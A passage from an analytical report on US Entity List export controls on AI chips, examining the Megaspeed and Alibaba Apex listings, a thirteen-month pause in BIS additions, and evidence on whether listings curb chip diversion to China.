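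The entry for PT Megaspeed International may still complicate that kind of screening, because BIS lists the company under Malaysia even though "PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian limited company. The company may simply have a Malaysian address.

BIS cited only a "significant risk" of diversion. It did not identify any chips that had reached an unauthorised user, or any site through which they might have passed. After an investigation of about two years, BIS used the ground that requires the least proof. Its evidence may have supported nothing stronger, or it may have relied on a finding of risk to keep the facts out of the rule and protect the criminal case.

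Megaspeed did not immediately respond to Reuters about the listing. A week earlier, it had issued its statement about lawful business. It had also opened an internal investigation, and it says published allegations about its business lack verifiable evidence.

Alibaba, the Chinese technology group that owns Apex, called the listing "erroneous" and said that Apex "has never diverted advanced computing chips subject to US export restrictions". It promised to pursue all legal avenues. Bloomberg reported that this may be the first time the United States has listed an Alibaba unit, and that the findings behind the decision are unclear.

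According to corporate records cited by Bloomberg and recounted by Stanciuc, Apex was set up in Singapore in July 2023 and signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024. The records show that it paid Megaspeed up to nearly $474 million in advance on 18 June 2024, with shares in Speedmatrix as collateral. A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the agreement let Megaspeed rent computing power to Alibaba and that the payment was a deposit. Young cloud companies often need a guaranteed customer before they can buy large numbers of chips. Customs records show that Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week of the payment.

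The timing suggests that Alibaba's money helped pay for the chips, but it does not show that any of them went to China. An Alibaba engineer could have used chips in a Southeast Asian data centre without anyone shipping them to China, and BIS did not issue its rule on remote access until November 2026. Alibaba's denial and BIS's ground for the listing can therefore both be true. Even if Apex never diverted a chip, the committee may reasonably see a risk in a Chinese-owned customer that finances a company under investigation for diversion. To get Apex removed from the list, Alibaba would have to persuade every voting member of the committee.

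The listing did little to change Apex's access to advanced chips, because the headquarters rule of November 2023 already covered Apex as a subsidiary of a Chinese company. The new restrictions apply mainly to everything else it might buy from American suppliers.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the day after the filing that investigations into Megaspeed and discussions with the American authorities were continuing. He did not want companies to use Singapore "as a conduit" for circumventing American export controls. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) also describes the Singaporean and American investigations as ongoing. Singapore's cooperation matters for enforcement because BIS agents carried out the 2025 check with its officials.

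### The thirteen-month pause

The seven firms were the first additions to the Entity List since October 2025, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. An earlier Reuters investigation, *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, found in June 2026 that BIS had posted no additions since October. The gap, which would last another five months, was already the longest in more than a decade, according to Philip Luck, who studies supply chains at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

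The committee had continued to vote on listings. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that it had approved the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and other companies for listing in 2025, but that Commerce had not published the decisions. Listings for more than 100 companies were pending. One of the two people said that at least 75 of these were Chinese firms in advanced chip production, chipmaking equipment and AI models. Commerce could delay publication because the regulations set no deadline for it.

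Several people attributed the pause to relations with China, saying that since late 2025 Kessler had tried to avoid listing Chinese parties for fear of raising tensions. That timing fits the trade deal the two countries announced on 1 November 2025, which suspended the Affiliates Rule. Rogelberg cites a New York Times report that Lutnick, too, argued inside the government that export restrictions would worsen the trade war. The sources describe Commerce as cautious but do not mention a formal promise to China to stop listing firms. BIS did not directly answer Reuters' questions about the pause, saying that it used many tools, including the Entity List, "on a daily basis".

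Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that trade policy was "overshadowing the use of a critical national security tool". China's foreign ministry again objected that the United States abuses the list to suppress Chinese companies. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) quotes the view that a pause, if real, would help stabilise relations.

The pause may also help explain why BIS has listed so few firms that only resell AI chips. A third source told Reuters that in 2025 officials had identified dozens of Chinese companies selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities, but that BIS had not listed them. The source did not say whether the committee had voted on them. The pause cannot explain why BIS listed so few resellers in the two years before 2025.

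It is harder to say how much of the delay over Megaspeed the pause explains. No report names Megaspeed among the approved companies. Kessler reportedly wanted to avoid listing Chinese parties. Megaspeed is Singaporean, but its case concerned chips reaching China and involved an Alibaba subsidiary, so it could easily have upset Beijing too. The criminal investigation and the trade truce overlapped for a year, and either could have kept Megaspeed off the list.

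The speed of the final step in Megaspeed's listing is also not a guide to other cases. BIS filed the rule within two weeks of a cabinet member's public complaint and did not add DeepSeek or CXMT at the same time. Companies that attract less attention may wait much longer, and outsiders would not normally know they were waiting.

Lutnick has agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December 2026. Knowing when an agency first proposed listing Megaspeed and when the ERC voted would settle much of the dispute. A long wait before the vote would suggest that the chair or a split among the departments caused the delay, while a long wait after it would suggest that Commerce alone did.

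## What is known about the listings' effects

A listing can hurt a firm without denying chips to its customers, so it helps to separate four outcomes: whether the listed firm lost supply, whether its customers did, whether substitutes appeared, and whether the total flow of diverted chips fell. A few well-reported cases provide evidence on the first three. Existing estimates of the total flow cannot isolate the effect of listings.

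### Sugon and Nettrix

BIS listed the server maker Sugon in June 2019. Sugon says it then laid off hundreds of employees, according to an August 2024 article in Asia Times. In December 2019 Qin Xiaoning, who had just stepped down as a Sugon vice president, led about 200 former Sugon employees in founding a new server maker, Nettrix. By the end of 2022 Nettrix had partnerships with more than a hundred suppliers, including Intel and Nvidia. In 2023 it was China's third-largest supplier of GPU servers.

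A New York Times investigation found from procurement documents that Nettrix had sold servers to several of the organisations that Sugon supplied. Nettrix denies helping Sugon bypass the restrictions and says its sales broke no rules. It may well be right about the rules, because BIS did not add it to the Entity List until March 2025, more than five years after its founding.

Sugon therefore seems to have lost business while some of its customers kept their supply. Some of the employees it laid off may be the ones who moved to Nettrix, which makes the layoffs weaker evidence of damage. Over the following years, Sugon also shifted towards processors from two Chinese designers, Hygon and Loongson.

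The Affiliates Rule might not have covered Nettrix even if it had existed at the time. Sugon told investors in February 2024 that it had no shareholding relationship with Nettrix, and Nettrix had never disclosed its shareholders.

### Inspur and Aivres

Inspur stayed in the server business after BIS listed its parent company in 2023 and six subsidiaries in March 2025. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news service, still called Inspur China's server leader in August 2025, when the company launched a new AI server. Inspur's sales would be a poor measure of the listings' effect because the market is growing quickly. DIGITIMES put China's AI server market at $22 billion in September 2025 and expected it to pass $100 billion by 2029, so a company could lose suppliers and market share and still report rising revenue. Profit margins and supplier disclosures would be better evidence, but Inspur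 disclosed less about its American business after the first listing.

According to a September 2026 Asia Times article, Inspur's Shenzhen-listed company began calling its wholly owned American unit Aivres Systems instead of Inspur Systems in August 2023, five months after BIS added its parent to the Entity List. The article also reports that the company's next annual report did not mention Aivres or any American operations. By November 2025, Inspur held a 33 percent stake in Aivres, according to the Wall Street Journal. Aivres kept the same offices and workforce after the name change, according to Eastern Mirror's summary of a New York Times investigation.

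Between April 2024 and February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia, including more than $3 billion in computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. The New York Times found that the computers ultimately served Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba. Aivres is American, so BIS cannot list it, and Nvidia's sales to Aivres inside the United States are not exports. The Affiliates Rule covers only foreign companies, and a 33 percent stake would be below its threshold anyway.

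In one of these sales, Aivres supplied the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat with 32 server racks containing about 2,300 Blackwell GPUs. Indosat operates the GPUs, and the Shanghai start-up INF Tech uses them remotely. Tom's Hardware, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that lawyers consider the arrangement legal. INF Tech says it does no research with military applications, according to PC Gamer.

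Aivres also appears to have supplied Megaspeed. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary had bought nearly $2 billion of advanced Nvidia products, mostly from the American branch of a Chinese company. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, identifies Megaspeed's suppliers as Aivres and Nvidia.

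The Wall Street Journal reported that some Aivres-built servers entered China after first reaching Southeast Asia, but the larger trade served Chinese customers through data centres abroad. None of this shows that Inspur's own factories in China received the chips. Inspur may have lost supply in China while Aivres, which it partly owned, kept selling Nvidia hardware to the same kind of customer.

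Aivres may not be unusual. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reported in November 2026 that at least two Californian customers of Nvidia have Chinese owners. Some of these companies leased or resold chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

### Nvidia chips in Chinese procurement records

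Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an has been on the Entity List since 2001. On 21 October 2026, it published a procurement result for two Nvidia H200 cards at 874,700 yuan, about $123,000. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), describes this as a purchase. EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier* (2026), however, notes that the result does not confirm delivery or the cards' origin.

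The supplier was a local company, Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology. The university also arranged access to H200s and other advanced Nvidia processors through five 2026 contracts to rent computing from Chinese companies, according to *Chinese university on US blacklist bought Nvidia H200 AI chips*, a summary of the Reuters findings. Renting may matter more than the two cards, because a university can use rented chips without taking delivery of them.

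The Harbin Institute of Technology bought a server with eight Nvidia A100s in July 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*. The Jinan Supercomputing Center, which is on the Entity List, still gets Nvidia AI products, according to Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026).

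For *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, reviewed Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. It found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million. Many of the chips were part of large orders for many products, and regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products often handled the sale. The examples include both awarded contracts, such as one for four A100s for a state telecommunications institute, and tenders that were still open, such as Shanghai Maritime University's request for two A800s.

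These quantities are tiny beside the thousands of chips in a large AI cluster. Listings may have pushed military-linked universities into buying a few cards at a time, but the small quantities are equally consistent with larger purchases not appearing in public records. C4ADS (2026) says that its counts almost certainly understate the true volume. A better test would compare listed and unlisted universities on the price they pay for the same chip, the delivery time, and how often their tenders attract no supplier.

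### Studies of suppliers and listed firms

The most detailed statistical evidence concerns American companies that sell to listed firms. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a 2024 New York Fed staff report revised in February 2025, Crosignani, Han and colleagues matched 732 Chinese entities that BIS had placed on the Entity List, the Unverified List or a list of military end users with a commercial database of supplier relationships. They compared American suppliers that had a listed customer with other exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before the listing to three years after.

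The affected suppliers also ended relationships with unlisted Chinese customers 50 to 75 percent more often than comparable exporters did, and formed 60 to 68 percent fewer new relationships with Chinese customers. The paper suggests they feared that later controls would target them or that a customer would resell to a listed firm. The suppliers did not make up the loss by finding customers in the United States or allied countries, and their revenue, profitability and employment fell.

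Affected suppliers' shares quickly fell by 2.5 percent relative to the return that standard market models predicted, a loss of $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in total. Some of that loss may have been temporary, since Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found in a follow-up study of mutual funds, *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, that affected suppliers' share prices later recovered.

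Listed Chinese firms formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers. Suppliers outside the United States that the controls did not affect also earned more revenue after BIS listed their Chinese customers. Both results suggest that the listed firms found substitutes, but they do not show whether the substitutes were as good or as cheap, or whether the firms' research slowed.

There are several reasons to be careful in applying this to chip diversion. The researchers could match only 92 of the 732 Chinese entities to suppliers in the database, and these are likely to be the larger ones. The database relies on filings, press releases and other public information, so a relationship that both sides stop mentioning can look like one that ended, as Inspur's reports illustrate. The main regressions also exclude 17 of 156 suppliers because the first listing of their customer did not produce their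 largest share-price fall. Including them gives similar but noisier results. The supplier data end in 2023, before BIS had listed most of the firms relevant to AI chips.

Small traders differ from the firms in this sample in ways that limit how well the findings apply to them. A trader may buy from another trader, and neither will appear in the database. Its orders are too small to move an American manufacturer's share price. It also has less to lose from being listed if its owner can register another company. The finding that large manufacturers grow wary of unfamiliar Chinese customers probably applies best. That wariness makes it harder for traders to buy directly, but it does not stop them from buying through someone else.

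### Estimates of smuggled chips

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for controlled chips on Chinese online marketplaces (CNAS 2025). Listings that gave a quantity averaged about 1,200 GPUs for servers and 400 for cards, which implies a total stock of around 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and likely unreliable, since sellers can advertise chips they don't have.

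Epoch AI built on that work by estimating the number of smuggled chips in two ways, one based on diversion and the other on resale. The two estimates should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip is diverted and then sold or passed on. The diversion estimate starts with indictments and investigative reporting, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each handles. Epoch AI ran simulations with a range of values for each uncertain quantity, and gave the diversion estimate more weight when it combined the results.

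| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. Epoch AI's central estimate would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. The two later estimates both use CNAS's work, so the three are not independent.

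The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central assumption is that authorities and journalists have found about a quarter of all smuggling, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases account for about 90 percent of the computing power in its table of alleged diversion. In one, prosecutors accuse people at the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of chips. The figure for the other, Megaspeed, is the gap between the 136,000 GPUs the company reportedly imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia counted at its sites. The missing chips may not have gone to China, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did.

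According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but such gaps can also arise when countries classify or attribute the same goods differently.

Estimated smuggling rose in 2025, when BIS made 45 of the 55 listings in the earlier table, but this does not show that the listings failed. Epoch AI's central estimate roughly tripled, from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. In April 2025 the government also restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, which gave buyers a new reason to smuggle. Newer chips also had more computing power per unit, so the estimated number of chips rose by only about two thirds.

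Most of the listed firms were server makers, chip designers or AI developers. None of the companies named in Epoch AI's table of alleged diversion is among the 55 listed firms, so there was little reason to expect those listings to reduce the total number of diverted chips by much. Even a listing that stopped 50,000 chips would be hard to detect, because the range of the estimate is more than a million chips wide. The quarterly figures can't be used to detect an effect either, because Epoch AI produces them by dividing its annual totals using assumptions about chip production and the timing of the H20 restrictions.

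### Why Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, the month after Commerce asked it for sales records and 17 months before the listing, so the listing cannot have caused the halt. The inquiry is the most likely cause. The Entity List and criminal law may also have contributed, if Nvidia foresaw a listing or a prosecution.

Stopping Nvidia's direct sales did not necessarily stop supply. Megaspeed had also bought from Aivres, and other server makers sold Nvidia hardware in the region. The Taiwanese company Gigabyte said that servers reportedly found in Shanghai had serial numbers matching those it shipped to a buyer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). Listing Megaspeed that summer would have blocked those sales only if Megaspeed or another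 listed company was a party to them.

An earlier listing would at least have warned other sellers. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's directory still described Megaspeed as an official cloud partner when BIS listed the company. A server maker checking Megaspeed's credentials could therefore have found Nvidia's endorsement and no public sign of the halt.

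The future effects of Megaspeed's listing will be hard to separate from those of other measures. The licence requirement for chips bound for Singapore and four other countries took effect at almost the same time. Malaysia and Singapore have stepped up their own investigations (Tom's Hardware, *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*). Nvidia had reportedly tightened its checks on AI servers by July 2026 in response to the Supermicro investigations (Chen, 2026, *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*). If Megaspeed now struggles to buy chips, any of these could be the reason. Its purchases of ordinary servers and spare parts would be a better test of the listing's effect, since the listing restricts those and the other measures mostly do not.

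### Deterrence and replacement

Crosignani and colleagues found that American suppliers cut back even on Chinese customers the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not listed, which is the best evidence that listings deter sellers. Sellers also face penalties. Bosch agreed to pay BIS about $36 million for supplying sensors and software worth $72 million to Huawei and its listed affiliates without a licence. Because the list is public, it is harder for sellers to claim they didn't know a customer was listed. Listed firms may have to pay more because their supply involves extra companies and greater risk.

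The Bosch case also supports the sceptics. Bosch supplied a very well-known listed firm for four years, and disclosed the sales itself. If a large company with a reputation to protect could do this for so long, a list will do less to restrain a small broker who expects nobody to check. Smuggled chips sell at a premium, and Epoch AI suggests they resell for 1.5 to two times the manufacturer's price. That premium could exist without any listings, because Chinese buyers need a licence for advanced chips anyway.

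Those who think the list fails because new firms replace listed ones can cite Nettrix. According to Tom's Hardware, the company became one of China's largest AI server makers within six months, but BIS took more than five years to list it. More recently, BIS published no additions for 13 months, and officials reportedly identified dozens of sellers in 2025 without listing them.

A partial reply is that slow listing is a fault in how the government uses the list, and is weak evidence of what prompt listings would do. Nettrix was also harder to create than the argument implies, because it needed about 200 experienced employees and the cooperation of major suppliers, which a prompt listing might have interrupted. A reseller needs neither, so the objection that new firms replace listed ones is much stronger for resellers than for server makers.

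Nettrix also grew under different rules. Until October 2022, a new Chinese server maker could lawfully buy Nvidia's best chips as long as BIS had not listed it. Since then, forming a new company has not been enough to avoid the chip controls. The January 2026 policy on H200s restored some of the advantage of being unlisted, though The Wire China reports that Beijing has limited that advantage by blocking Chinese companies from importing the chips.
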